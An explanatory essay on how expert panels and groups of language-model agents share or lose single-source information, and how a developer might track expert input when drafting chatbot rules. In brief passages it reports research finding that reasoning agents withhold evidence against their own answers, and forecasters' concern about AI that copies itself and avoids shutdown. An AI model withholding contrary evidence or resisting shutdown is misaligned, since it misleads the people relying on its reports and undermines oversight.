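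Across 12 models, groups solved an average of 26% of HiddenBench tasks when agents took turns, and 83% with the best version of Consilience. DeepSeek-V4-Pro went from 43% to 100%. Groups whose agents all had every fact and voted without discussion solved 70%. The gain from Consilience was smaller on a second set of tasks about planning group travel, where the best version raised the average from 50% to 67%.

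The best controller on HiddenBench was also the simplest. It followed a short list of fixed rules, such as "if the group is confident but has heard little new evidence, challenge the leading answer", and beat a trained neural network (77%) and a language model (80%) in the same role. The check in step 5 seems to have added little, because the fixed rules averaged about 82% on the same 12 models without it. Asking a quiet agent for its facts mattered most of the four moves.

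The facilitator of a human panel can't rewind a meeting to try four different questions, but she can follow simple rules, such as asking whoever has said least for something nobody has mentioned yet. With people, this might bring out more facts without improving the decision, as happened in the host-city experiment.

### Newer models and different set-ups

The 30% average comes from 2025 models in plain discussion, and HiddenBench scores depend heavily on the set-up. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, October 2026) reported that groups of Qwen3-8B agents solved 64% of the tasks without special training, compared with 15% for the same model in Babu and colleagues' plain discussions. Chen and colleagues let the agents reason at length before their final answers, which may explain part of the gap.

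They then trained the model to share better, which raised its score to 75%. The training rewards an agent for sharing a fact according to how much the fact should raise the other agents' probability for the correct answer. If a fact takes two listeners from 25% to 50%, the agent earns one bit for each, or two in total. An agent earns nothing for repeating something everyone knows, whereas human groups tend to reward such repetition.

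*Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes the newest models tested. Its experiments, from August and September 2026, used nine models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Discussion improved accuracy on HiddenBench considerably, but less when agents hid their disagreement.

Mansuri and colleagues explain this with a simple model of a group in which nearly everyone starts out wrong. Let c be how often an agent that disagrees with the majority publicly goes along with it, and a how often it then adopts the majority's answer privately. Let γ be the rate at which agents who see open disagreement move to the right answer, minus the rate at which they move away from it. The correct minority grows only if (1 − c)γ > ca, or equivalently c < γ/(γ + a). If γ is 0.2 and a is 0.6, the group can recover only if agents who disagree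 publicly go along with the majority less than a quarter of the time.

In all six models that Mansuri and colleagues tested with more and less reasoning, discussion helped more when reasoning was switched off or turned down. Reasoning models tended to share evidence for their own answer and withhold evidence against it. They also tended to adopt the majority's answer privately, so telling them to share more can't fully solve the problem. This behavior looks more like the human pattern than GPT-4.1's simple failure to mention facts, but it isn't evidence that agents would miss the same facts as a particular group of people.

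### Replaying real discussions

A more direct test is to have agents repeat discussions that people have already had. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) did this with the discussions of 100 online groups that had worked on a logic puzzle. Participants see several cards and choose which ones to turn over to test a rule, such as "every card with a vowel has an even number on the back." The right answer is to turn over the vowels and the odd numbers, but many people get it wrong.

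Shao created one agent for each participant and gave it the answer that person had chosen before the discussion. The agents didn't see what people said in the discussion. All of them ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in either chat or reasoning mode. Shao then compared how often all members of a group ended with the same answer.

| Groups that ended in full agreement | People | Agents, chat mode | Agents, reasoning mode |
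|---|---|---|---|
| 45 groups in which every person spoke | 51% | 85% | 96% |
| 98 groups, using the answers people submitted | 52% | 86% | 96% |
| All 100 groups, using everyone's last recorded answer | 24% | 86% | 96% |

The last row exaggerates the gap, because about a fifth of the people never posted and the records kept their old answers. The first two rows are fairer comparisons, and they show an overstatement of about 34 percentage points in chat mode and 44 in reasoning mode. Shao chose these two comparisons after seeing the results, but the planned comparison of all 100 groups gives a result in the same direction.

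Agreement was also a poor sign of accuracy. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern", so that the agents couldn't rely on a familiar answer, 99% of the reasoning groups still agreed, and 74% of all the groups agreed on a wrong answer.

Some of this agreement arose without discussion. When Shao hid the agents' messages from each other on the original puzzle, 91% of the reasoning groups still agreed unanimously. The agents were copies of one model solving the same puzzle, and many abandoned their assigned answers. In the main test, only 17% of reasoning agents kept their assigned answer throughout. In chat mode, by contrast, full agreement fell from 87% to 31% when agents couldn't read each other's messages.

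A developer can't correct for this by subtracting 34 points from a simulated panel's agreement. In a small trial with five groups of students discussing the ethics of AI in hiring, the agents' views converged less than the students' had. Writing rules for a chatbot is more like that discussion than like a logic puzzle. Twenty students are too few to establish a pattern, but the trial is a reason not to assume that simulated panels always overstate agreement.

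The agents also rarely stayed silent. Only 0.2% of them said nothing, compared with about 20% of the people. If the OCD specialist's warning is most likely to be lost because she never mentions it, a rehearsal in which almost every agent speaks won't reveal the problem.

### Simulated experts

*Scalable Delphi* (2026) describes a panel for estimating risks in which a language model plays every expert as well as the mediator. Each simulated expert gives an estimate with reasons, receives anonymous feedback on the whole panel's answers, and revises its estimate. The experts all use the same model and the same evidence, and differ only in the persona described in the prompt. Strictly speaking, no member of such a panel has information that is unavailable to the others.

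Copies of one model may share the same gaps in knowledge. Suppose each clinician has a 20% chance of knowing about a certain risk. If ten clinicians' knowledge is independent, the chance that at least one of them knows is 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If a model has the same 20% chance and its copies all know the same things, ten copies still have only a 20% chance between them. Real clinicians share much of their training, so their advantage is smaller than this, and mixing models from different companies might reduce it further.

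Personas may still help a model bring up what it already knows. A copy playing an OCD specialist might well warn about reassurance, which the published literature covers, when a copy playing a general therapist would not. But it can't report what a real specialist noticed last month in patients who use chatbots unless somebody has written it down. A simulated panel is therefore weakest on unwritten firsthand knowledge, which is what a developer most needs a real panel for.

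The direct evidence on simulated experts is discouraging so far. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026), models answered security surveys while playing particular experts. Each model's answers varied from run to run and had little in common with the human experts' answers. The human experts also disagreed with each other, so no simulation could have matched them all. The paper recommends using simulated experts to explore a subject and suggest hypotheses, but advises against using them to replace individual judgments.

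HiddenBench and Consilience can't show that agents would do any better as experts. Unlike a specialist with 20 years of practice, an agent whose prompt contains a private fact doesn't have to recall the fact or decide whether it is still true, and it has no skill that is hard to put into words.

A developer could still use agents for a first test of a procedure. It could give one agent the fact about reassurance, have the group draft a rule, and check whether the exception is still there after merging and voting. If the exception disappears in most runs, the developer should probably review the procedure before asking nine clinicians to use it. If the exception remains, the developer has learned much less, because clinicians can ignore a fact that agents would have used.

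## Delphi, nominal groups and forecasting panels: asking members separately first

AI agents did best on hidden profiles when each stated all its facts in its first message. People can't list what they know so easily, but a developer can at least ask each expert to write down her thoughts before hearing from the others. Delphi, the nominal group technique and the IDEA protocol all start this way. They differ in what happens next, and so in where the OCD specialist's warning could still get lost.

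### Delphi

Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, developed Delphi in the 1950s. The experts answer in writing and never meet.

1. A coordinator sends everyone the same questions, and each expert answers alone, ideally with reasons.
2. The coordinator sends back a summary of the answers, such as the median and the range, together with the reasons but without names.
3. The experts answer again. They can change their answers or explain why they haven't.
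4. This continues for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers settle, and the coordinator usually reports the final median.

Delphi mainly helps the specialist say what she knows, because she doesn't have to wait for a turn or contradict a senior colleague in person. It also records her comment in her own words. But the questions still have to remind her of the problem, and colleagues who don't understand her comment can't ask what she means. A coordinator who cuts forty comments down to a page may also leave hers out.

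In an early trial that Dalkey and Helmer published in 1963, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American arms production by a set amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and their final answers ranged from 167 to 360. Nobody could check whether the later answers were better.

Delphi did fairly well in studies that could check its accuracy. In a 1999 review, Rowe and Wright counted 16 comparisons between Delphi and a plain average of separate answers. Delphi was more accurate in 12 and less accurate in two. It also beat ordinary discussion groups in five of eight comparisons and lost in one, but had no consistent advantage over other structured methods.

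Experts can also move towards the group's answer for no good reason. In the early 1970s, Cyphert and Gant ran a Delphi on the goals of a school of education and falsely told members that the group had rated one unpopular item highly. The members then raised their ratings of it. Seeing other members' written reasons gives some protection against this. In a 1996 experiment, Rowe and Wright found that people who saw others' reasons changed their forecasts less often than people who saw only statistics, but the changes they made tended to be improvements.

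### The nominal group technique

Delbecq and Van de Ven developed the nominal group technique around 1970 for planning meetings. The name refers to the opening minutes, when members sit together but are a group in name only.

1. Everyone writes down ideas in silence.
2. Each member reads out one item in turn, and the facilitator puts it on a board in the member's own words. They keep going round until the lists are empty.
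3. The group goes through the board item by item, so that members can ask what each one means.
4. Each member privately ranks the most important items, and the facilitator adds up the ranks.

The nominal group technique suits a policy panel better than most forms of Delphi because it produces a list of risks or rules instead of a number. The specialist gets a turn to speak, and her point is recorded accurately and discussed at least briefly.

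When members take turns reading out one item each, an item low on someone's list may come up late. In a panel of nine, if each item takes a minute and nobody runs out, a member's fifth item won't come up until at least 36 minutes have passed. A facilitator could ask members to start with whatever they think nobody else has written.

The ranking is a bigger danger. Suppose each of the nine members gives five points to their favourite rule, four to the next and so on down to one. A rule that only the specialist supports then gets at most five points, while a bland rule that everyone puts third gets 27.

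Asking members separately first is a good way to produce ideas. In 1974, Van de Ven and Delbecq had 60 groups of seven describe the job of a student dormitory counsellor. Nominal groups and Delphi groups both produced more ideas than groups that simply talked. The evidence on accuracy is weaker. Graefe and Armstrong (2011) asked 227 people ten factual questions with percentages as answers, and found no significant overall difference in accuracy between face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets. Nominal groups were little more accurate than a plain average of their members' first answers. Nobody in that experiment held facts that the others lacked, so it can't show how well any of these methods brings such facts out.

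### The IDEA protocol

IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. It combines a private first answer with a real conversation.

1. Each expert studies the question alone and gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and her confidence that the truth lies between the two extremes.
2. The experts see each other's estimates without names and discuss them with a facilitator. They compare evidence and clear up what the question means, but they don't have to agree.
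3. Each expert privately gives a second estimate.
4. The facilitator averages the second estimates.

The discussion lets colleagues take up the specialist's point, which Delphi's written rounds do poorly. Nobody has to win a vote, but averaging can still hide a lone warning, as it did with the psychiatrists' scores.

Hemming and colleagues (2018) used IDEA with 76 people in eight groups, who estimated 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef. The group averages nearly always beat the individuals, and discussion improved both. Part of the benefit of discussion came from clearing up ambiguous wording, so the improvement doesn't prove that members learned new facts from each other. Results were weaker in a harder test, in which Marcoci and colleagues (2024) had groups judge whether findings from early COVID-19 research would hold up when other scientists repeated the studies. After discussion,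 experienced participants classified 61% of the claims correctly and beginners 69%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Asking for an estimate first also has a drawback. In the experiment by Faulmüller and colleagues, students who named a favourite after reading one list rarely changed their minds when they received the other lists. An expert who commits to a number may likewise stick to it after reading her colleagues' evidence, even if nobody else has seen the number. It would be safer to ask for facts and risks first and collect estimates only after everyone has read them. The nominal group technique comes closest to this order.

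### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest trial in which people answered questions about AI risk separately and then discussed them took place in 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the tournament ran from June to October with 80 subject experts, 32 of them in AI, and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts about the near future. They estimated the chances of disasters from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other causes.

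The participants first forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's answers. They then revised their forecasts in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. In the third stage, the organisers merged these teams so that experts and superforecasters had to argue with each other. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts. At every stage, participants wrote down their reasons, which came to more than five million words, and teammates voted on whose comments deserved cash prizes.

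Karger, one of the organisers, gave the following estimates in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

| Chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Private forecasts at the start | 6% | 0.5% |
| Forecasts at the end | 3% | 0.38% |

The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, almost entirely because the experts lowered their estimates. Their estimate of the risk was 12 times as high as the superforecasters' at the start and still about eight times as high at the end. Karger doesn't put much weight on the change, which could also reflect news about AI safety that came out during the tournament.

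Avital Morris and the Forecasting Research Institute wrote afterwards that the organisers had expected argument to bring the two sides together, but that participants disagreed on the most disputed questions nearly as much at the end as at the beginning.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, especially when no result in their lifetimes would embarrass them. The evidence for this is that people who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried the others were.

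There are more ordinary explanations too. Some participants said they were tired by the time experts and superforecasters met, and that comment threads were a poor place to settle such complicated questions. About half the experts dropped out before the end, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Karger acknowledges that the organisers didn't put people on calls together or guide them towards the points where they disagreed.

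Karger also followed the arguments as they happened. When an expert based a forecast on a philosopher's published estimate, a superforecaster replied that this was only one man's opinion, and the exchange made no progress. On other questions, people changed their forecasts after a teammate pointed out a fact they had forgotten. These are anecdotes, but they are encouraging for the OCD specialist, who can offer a specific mechanism rather than relying on her reputation.

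The tournament can't show whether private forecasts preserved more of what individuals knew, because no comparison group started with a discussion. But unlike OpenAI's 2024 workshops, it produced a written record of each person's reasons from before anyone had talked, including those of experts who later dropped out. A researcher could search this record for arguments that only one person made and count how many appeared in the teams' later explanations.

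The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* analyses 38 of the shorter-range questions that now have answers. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and the median forecast beat individual forecasters. But both groups underestimated AI progress. Experts gave probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44% to the scores that language models later achieved on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and superforecasters gave only 9%, 7% and 20%. Taking the median can't correct a mistake that most of the panel shares. Accuracy on these questions had no clear link with beliefs about long-term risk, so the results don't settle which side was right about extinction.

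The disagreement matters to anyone who uses the forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a report on whether faster science does more good than harm, treated the tournament as the best available source on future biological disasters. Rodriguez points out in the interview that the report's results depended heavily on whether it used the experts' figures or the superforecasters'.

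### Looking for the cause of the disagreement

The organisers then tried a smaller, more structured panel. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 22 forecasters and experts chosen because they disagreed. The worried side put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 25% and the sceptics at 0.1%. Participants spent roughly 50 to 100 hours on the subject, and by the end most could explain the other side's arguments, but their estimates had barely moved.

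The researchers had hoped that the two sides would disagree about the next few years, because events could then show who was right. They asked participants how their estimates would change if particular events happened by 2030. Learning the answer to even the best of these questions would be expected to narrow the gap of about 25 percentage points by only about one point.

Both sides said they would worry more if an independent evaluator found that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would raise the sceptics' estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but they saw only a 1% chance of it, so the expected increase was 0.009 percentage points (0.01 × 0.9).

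The panel found unexpected agreement. Sceptics put the chance of very powerful AI by 2100 at 90%, and the worried side put it at 88%. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics saw a 30% chance of a set of very bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, and the worried side saw 40%. So a large part of their dispute was about timing. Averaging the two sides' forecasts of 25% and 0.1% would have given about 12.6%, which neither side believed, and would have hidden where they agreed.

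For a policy panel, learning where members agree and disagree is more useful than getting them to converge. If a developer knows that two clinicians agree that reassurance can worsen OCD but disagree about how soon, the developer can write a better rule than if they know only that the clinicians' average concern is 3 out of 5.

### A Delphi study of AI risks

In a Delphi study between September and November 2025, 272 AI experts from 37 countries assessed 24 kinds of AI risk by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. In the second and third rounds, the experts saw charts of everyone's answers and anonymous comments explaining them. On average, they gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual.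 With practical, affordable precautions, five risks stayed above 10%.

These figures are not comparable with the tournament's, which used a much stricter definition of catastrophe. The experts were also risk specialists without a record of accurate forecasting, and some had nominated themselves. After three rounds, they still disagreed sharply about how likely the worst outcomes were.

The list of 24 risks came from earlier research. An expert who knew of a 25th could mention it in a comment, but nobody would rate it. The comments also showed that experts gave low ratings to possible harm to AI systems themselves partly because the scale measured harm to people and institutions. The researchers therefore warned readers not to take the ratings as a judgment that the subject was unimportant, which is how they would have looked without the comments.

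Comments matter just as much when a panel reports a median. Suppose nine experts forecast the year in which AI will outperform professionals at most office work, and the median is 2050. The median would still be 2050 if the earliest forecast moved from 2045 to 2030, so only the written comments could show whether that forecaster knew something the others didn't.

### Why an average counts shared evidence too heavily

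Suppose nine clinicians estimate what percentage of people who keep asking a chatbot the same health question have OCD. Their shared evidence is a survey they have all read, in which 10 of 100 such people had OCD. Each clinician also has private evidence from 100 such people seen in her own practice, of whom 30 on average had OCD.

If all these people are equally typical, the clinicians together have evidence on 1,000 people, of whom 280 have OCD, so the best estimate is 28%. But each clinician alone has evidence on only 200 people, so her estimate falls halfway between the rate in the survey and the rate in her own practice. The nine estimates average 20%.

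The average is too low because every clinician gives the survey half the weight, although it is only a tenth of the panel's evidence. Even with 90 clinicians, the average would still be 20%, while the pooled evidence would point to almost 30%.

Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, propose also asking each member what the others will say on average. A clinician knows that her colleagues have read the survey, but not what they have seen in practice. Her best guess about their patients is her own estimate, which averages 20%. She therefore expects their answers to average 15%, halfway between 10% and 20%.

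The clinicians' own answers are 5 points higher than the answers they expect from each other, a sign that their private evidence points higher than the shared evidence. The simplest correction, the minimal pivot, adds this difference to the average:

20% + (20% − 15%) = 25%

This is closer to 28% than the plain average was. A developer who also knew that each clinician gave her own evidence half the weight could do better still. Dividing the 5-point difference by one half gives 10 points, which puts the private evidence at 30% and the shared evidence at 10%. Combining them in the right proportions gives 28%. The minimal pivot makes only a cautious correction because developers rarely know the weights. *Neutral Pivoting* (Rilling, 2024) proposes a more aggressive correction.

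*Eliciting and Aggregating Forecasts When Information is Shared*, Palley's dissertation with one controlled experiment and two on real forecasts, reports that the minimal pivot could significantly outperform the average. But when Palley and Soll asked people to estimate how often a biased coin would land on one side, the correction helped most when the true figure was near 50% and less when it was near 0 or 100%, a limit that matters for rare risks.

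The minimal pivot also depends on people predicting each other's estimates sensibly, which the most worried participants in the 2022 tournament did not do. If a panel's own estimates of a risk average 1% and its members expect the others to say 3%, the method gives −1%, which is impossible for a probability.

The private evidence may be biased too. Clinicians mostly see people who have sought treatment, so all nine practices could have a higher share of people with OCD than the general population. The survey might then be closer to the truth, and the correction would make the panel's estimate less accurate.

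### When the minority is right

Asking people to predict how others will answer can also help with questions whose right answer isn't a number. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) argue in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* that voting favours shallow information that many people have over specialised knowledge, and that adjusting for people's confidence doesn't reliably solve this. Their method picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

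Suppose the nine clinicians vote on whether repeated reassurance tends to make OCD worse. Three say yes and six say no. The three know that their view is unusual and expect 30% of the panel to share it. The other six can't think why anyone would say yes and expect 10% to do so. The average prediction is about 17%, but 33% say yes, so the method's answer is yes.

In tests that ranged from the capitals of American states to dermatologists' judgments of skin lesions, this method made about a fifth fewer errors than majority voting. It is less dependable when only one member dissents. An OCD specialist and a colleague with a mistaken pet theory both know that they are outnumbered, so their votes and predictions could look identical. The method also depends on asking the right question. If the questionnaire doesn't mention reassurance, the method can't recover the specialist's warning from the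 answers.

### Numbers without reasons, experts without names

To write a rule, a developer needs to know that reassurance can become part of a ritual, and ideally how a model might recognise this. It can't write one from a figure like "28%". Karger similarly argues that government officials find it hard to rely on a "black box number" from strangers, and easier to rely on analysts who explain which mechanisms matter.

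Estimates of rare events also depend on how people are asked. In a survey the organisers ran alongside the tournament, members of the public put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 2%. After seeing a list of unlikely events with their true probabilities, the same people gave a median of one in 30 million. Some seem to have simply picked the lowest number on the list, because when the researchers removed the lowest examples in a later survey, several people chose the new lowest one. A panel's written reasons are probably more stable than its estimates of tiny risks.

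Anonymity protects a junior therapist from being ignored because of her rank, but it also hides that she is the only member who treats OCD. Her colleagues can't check what she has seen in her practice, so they have good reason to want to know her field. A coordinator could label each comment with the writer's speciality and leave out names and titles. On a small panel this may identify the writer, but it would still remove some of the pressure of a face-to-face meeting.

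In a variant of Delphi called Policy Delphi, the coordinator looks for the main conflicts between experts and asks for the arguments on each side, rather than aiming for agreement. In 2024, twenty-nine European AI experts took part in one about the future of AI governance. For rules that depend on values as well as facts, this seems a better model than repeating the questions until the answers converge.

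### When separate advice is worse

Experts who want to look competent may be less candid alone than in a group. *Independent versus collective expertise* (Catonini, Kurbatov and Stepanov, 2024) uses an economic model to compare experts who advise a decision-maker separately with experts who first share what they know. In the model, sharing first produces more informative advice when one answer already looks likely, while separate advice is more informative when no answer does.

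Suppose, as a simplified example, that everyone starts out 80% sure that reassurance is harmless, and each expert has private evidence that is right 70% of the time. An expert whose evidence suggests harm should put the chance of harm at 37%. If she wants to be right and to look competent, she will still answer "harmless". So will everyone else, so the developer learns nothing by asking them separately.

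If two experts compare notes and both have evidence of harm, the probability of harm rises to 58%, and they can report it with some confidence. HSE, the Russian university where one of the economists works, summarizes the research in *Independent Experts More Effective Than Collective Expertise in Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, which describes this as experts reinforcing each other's doubts.

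Now suppose everyone starts at 50%. One piece of evidence is enough to make either answer 70% likely, so each expert reports honestly. If the developer asks them separately, it can see that five found evidence of harm and four didn't. A single joint answer might not show how close the decision was.

The question about reassurance probably belongs to the first case, since most clinicians would expect a kind and accurate answer to do no harm. That is a reason to let experts talk before they give their final advice. But talking helps the OCD specialist only if someone else on the panel has similar doubts. If she is the only one, the others' evidence will count against hers, and the panel's joint answer may be as reassuring as nine answers given separately.

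The model also gives every expert the same kind of signal, but the specialist's evidence on OCD is much better than her colleagues'. If hers were right 90% of the time, she would put the chance of harm at 69% and have reason to say so even if no one else did. A developer can make her more likely to speak up by asking her specifically about OCD, and by asking for possible exceptions to a rule as well as a verdict on it. She could then mention the danger without staking her reputation on the usual answer being wrong.

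## A drafting procedure that tracks each expert's contributions

Asking experts separately achieves little if nobody keeps track of their answers afterwards. The procedure proposed below is meant to do that. Researchers have tested some of its steps individually, mostly on students. The other steps rest only on inference, and nobody has tested the whole procedure. It needs a panel, a facilitator, and a clerk who isn't on the panel and has no say over the rules.

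1. Each expert reads the same scenarios and, working alone, writes down risks, facts and proposed rules, with a reason for each. Experiments on the nominal group technique support this as a way to get more ideas. That more of those ideas would then reach a policy is inference.

2. The clerk numbers the items, merges true duplicates and marks the single-source items. Two items are duplicates only if they would lead to the same reply in every scenario, and both writers have to agree. "Take care with anxious users" is therefore not a duplicate of the OCD specialist's warning. This step is inference.

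3. The facilitator tells the whole panel who knows which field. This step has direct experimental support. Stasser and colleagues (1995), in *Expert Roles and Information Exchange During Discussion*, gave groups of three a murder mystery. Groups mentioned more unshared clues, and named the right suspect more often, when everyone knew who had extra information about which suspect. Merely warning members individually that they would get more information about one suspect did not help.

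4. Discussion starts with the single-source items, and nobody says which rules they favour until the panel has gone through them. Good evidence supports holding back preferences, and Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2010), in *Knowing others' preferences degrades the quality of group decisions*, found a likely reason: people who learn the others' preferences first pay less attention to the facts. Putting single-source items first is inference.

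5. The panel drops an item only for a reason it can write down, such as contrary evidence, a rule that already covers the case, or a risk too small to deserve the space. "Most of us don't see the need" is not a reason. If the panel can't agree, the developer gets both arguments. This is mostly inference, though the research on advisers in the National Communication Association's *Why Can't Groups Focus on New Information?* points the same way.

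6. The clerk keeps a log that shows, for each numbered item, which rule now contains it or why the panel dropped it. The developer's editors add to the log whenever they cut or merge a rule. This is inference.

7. Whoever wrote an item supplies a conversation in which it should matter, and the clerk runs that conversation on a model several times, with and without the rule. The OCD specialist would supply the man's fifth question about the door handle. PolicyPad's private testing already lets experts try rules this way, but whether testing keeps more items in a policy is inference.

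Announcing who knows what may backfire if members compete. *Assigned experts with competitive goals withhold information in group decision making* (Toma, Vasiljevic and colleagues, 2013) tested this on 48 groups of three investigating a road accident. When members cooperated, groups mentioned 93% of their unshared facts if the experimenter had announced who knew more about which suspect, and 83% otherwise. When each member wanted to be first with the answer, the announcement seemed to reduce sharing (45% with it, 63% without), though this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

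The log could start such a race if experts believe the developer is counting how many of each expert's items are kept. The developer would be wise to pay everyone equally and never publish a tally by person.

### How much survives without tracking

The closest published figures come from *Information Sharing and Cognitive Centrality*, which analysed 25 groups of business executives choosing a president for a division of a fictional company. Each executive first spent an hour at a computer reading about four candidates. They could open any item but did not have time to open them all, so what each person knew depended on what they chose to read. This setup is closer to a real panel than one in which the researchers hand out the facts.

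On average, the members of a group had read 316 items between them. Of these, 85 were shared, meaning every member had read them, and 44 were unshared, meaning only one member had. Each group ended by writing a list of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses. The lists included 2.5% of the shared items and 0.4% of the unshared ones, or about two shared items per group and one unshared item for every five or six groups.

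Both rates are low because nobody would list hundreds of items, so the ratio between them, about six to one, is more informative. Much of the gap arose before anyone wrote anything down, since groups mentioned 12.7% of their shared items and only 3.7% of their unshared ones. Items mentioned more than once were about twice as likely to reach the list as items mentioned only once (29% against 14%). This is a reason for a facilitator to return to single-source items, although groups may have repeated items because they found them important.

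The executives may also have been right to leave out many unshared items. Among 576 other executives who did the same exercise, 85% had opened the average shared item, but only 30% had opened the average unshared one. An item's popularity with these outsiders was a better predictor of whether a group would mention it than the number of group members who had read it. Information that only one expert has may therefore be less important on average, so a low survival rate doesn't prove that a panel has lost anything valuable.

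### A worked example

Suppose four clinicians are drafting a policy on health anxiety. Before they meet, each writes a list of items, and together the lists contain 30 different items. Twelve of these appear on all four lists, and each of the other 18 appears on only one.

Under ordinary drafting, the clerk seals the lists and the panel discusses the policy without them. If each clinician has a 30% chance of mentioning any item she knows, the panel will hear about nine of the 12 shared items and five of the 18 single-source items. In this example, six of those nine and three of those five reach the final policy. Under tracked drafting, the panel considers all 30 items and drops three shared and seven single-source items for stated reasons. Outside experts later judge 12 of the 18 single-source items valid and six invalid.

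| | Ordinary drafting | Tracked drafting |
|---|---|---|
| Shared items that survive | 6 of 12 (50%) | 9 of 12 (75%) |
| Single-source items that survive | 3 of 18 (17%) | 11 of 18 (61%) |
| Valid single-source items that survive | 2 of 12 (17%) | 9 of 12 (75%) |
| Invalid single-source items that survive | 1 of 6 (17%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |

The numbers are invented, so they illustrate how to compare the two methods but are not evidence that the procedure works. The survival rate rises by 44 percentage points for single-source items and by 25 points for shared items. More than half of the single-source gain could therefore come from keeping more items of both kinds. The remaining 19 points are the extra benefit to single-source items.

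The gap between the two survival rates would be misleading by itself. A panel that kept two of the 12 shared items and three of the 18 single-source ones would have no gap, despite losing five-sixths of each. The last two rows matter most to a developer. Here, tracking adds seven good rules and one bad one, which is worthwhile unless the bad rule is dangerous.

### The missing experiment

To test whether tracking helps, researchers could randomly assign panels of four clinicians to ordinary or tracked drafting. Every clinician would first write a private list. In the ordinary panels, the researchers would keep these lists and the panel would not see them again. Both kinds of panel would use the same scenarios and model. They would also have the same total time, because otherwise any benefit might come only from working longer.

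Writing a list could also help the ordinary panels by jogging their members' memories, in which case the experiment would understate the benefit of the full procedure. Researchers could test for this by adding a third set of panels that write no lists. They could compare these panels with the others only on the quality of their policies, because survival rates are calculated from the lists.

Outside experts would judge whether each item was valid. The researchers would first rewrite all the items in a similar style and shuffle them, so that the judges couldn't tell who had written an item, how many people had written it or whether it had survived. At least two judges should work in the item's own field, since general clinicians might reject the OCD specialist's warning for the same reasons as her colleagues. It would also help to ask the judges separately whether an item is true and whether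 it matters enough to include.

Córdova and colleagues offer a good template for the rest of the design. They registered their main prediction about information sharing in advance, randomly assigned whole groups, and had two people independently code 22% of the transcripts to check that they agreed. Here, coders would match each item to the final rules without knowing which kind of panel wrote the rules. Clinicians would then grade a model's replies to new conversations under each policy, because a rule may be included in the policy without changing what the model does.

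The main difficulty is recruiting enough clinicians. Suppose survival rates vary between panels with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 15 points. They would need about 28 panels of each kind (2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (20/15)²), or 224 clinicians, 25 times as many as took part in OpenAI's 2024 workshops. They would need far fewer to detect an effect as large as the one in the worked example.

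### Wrong items, long policies and experts' time

A lone expert may be wrong, and her colleagues may know too little to notice. The procedure guarantees that the panel will discuss her item, but not that the policy will include it. Each item should come with its evidence, even if that is only "I've seen this in about ten patients". *Information Sharing and Cognitive Centrality* describes a 1996 experiment by Parks and Cowlin in which groups were more likely to mention unshared facts when they could check them during the discussion. When a claim rests on one person's practice, the clerk could send it to a second specialist outside the panel, which is much easier than giving that specialist a seat.

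Length is a more awkward problem, because the tracked policy in the example has 20 rules and the ordinary one has nine. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) had five models write short essays while following between 10 and 160 rules, such as avoiding certain words and using a set opening. Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 94% of essays with 10 rules, 75% with 20 and 24% with 40. With 80 rules, no model followed them all in more than 2% of essays.

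This measure makes long policies look worse than they are, because one broken rule counts as a complete failure. If Claude broke rules independently, a 75% success rate with 20 rules would mean it followed each rule about 98.6% of the time, or 19.7 of the 20 on average. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, measured success rule by rule and estimated that even GPT-4o mini, a small and old model, could handle about 37 word-replacement rules with 95% of replacements correct.

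Other tests are less encouraging. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models on up to 12 constraints. With seven constraints, the strongest model met all of them less than half the time, and 12 of the models fell below half with three or fewer. But in all these tests, every rule applied to the same answer. Most rules in a mental health policy are irrelevant to any one conversation, and a developer might be able to give the model only those that could apply.

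Developers can also shorten or reorganise a policy. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) tested a rewrite in which a language model groups the rules, merges redundant ones and adds a note on which rule takes priority when two conflict. This helped weaker models but was unnecessary for stronger ones. A priority note would suit the exception for OCD, but merging rules could delete that exception, so the clerk should check any rewritten policy against the log. In research that Kutomanov reviews, some models followed early instructions more reliably and others later ones, so the clerk should also repeat the test in step 7 on the complete policy in its final order.

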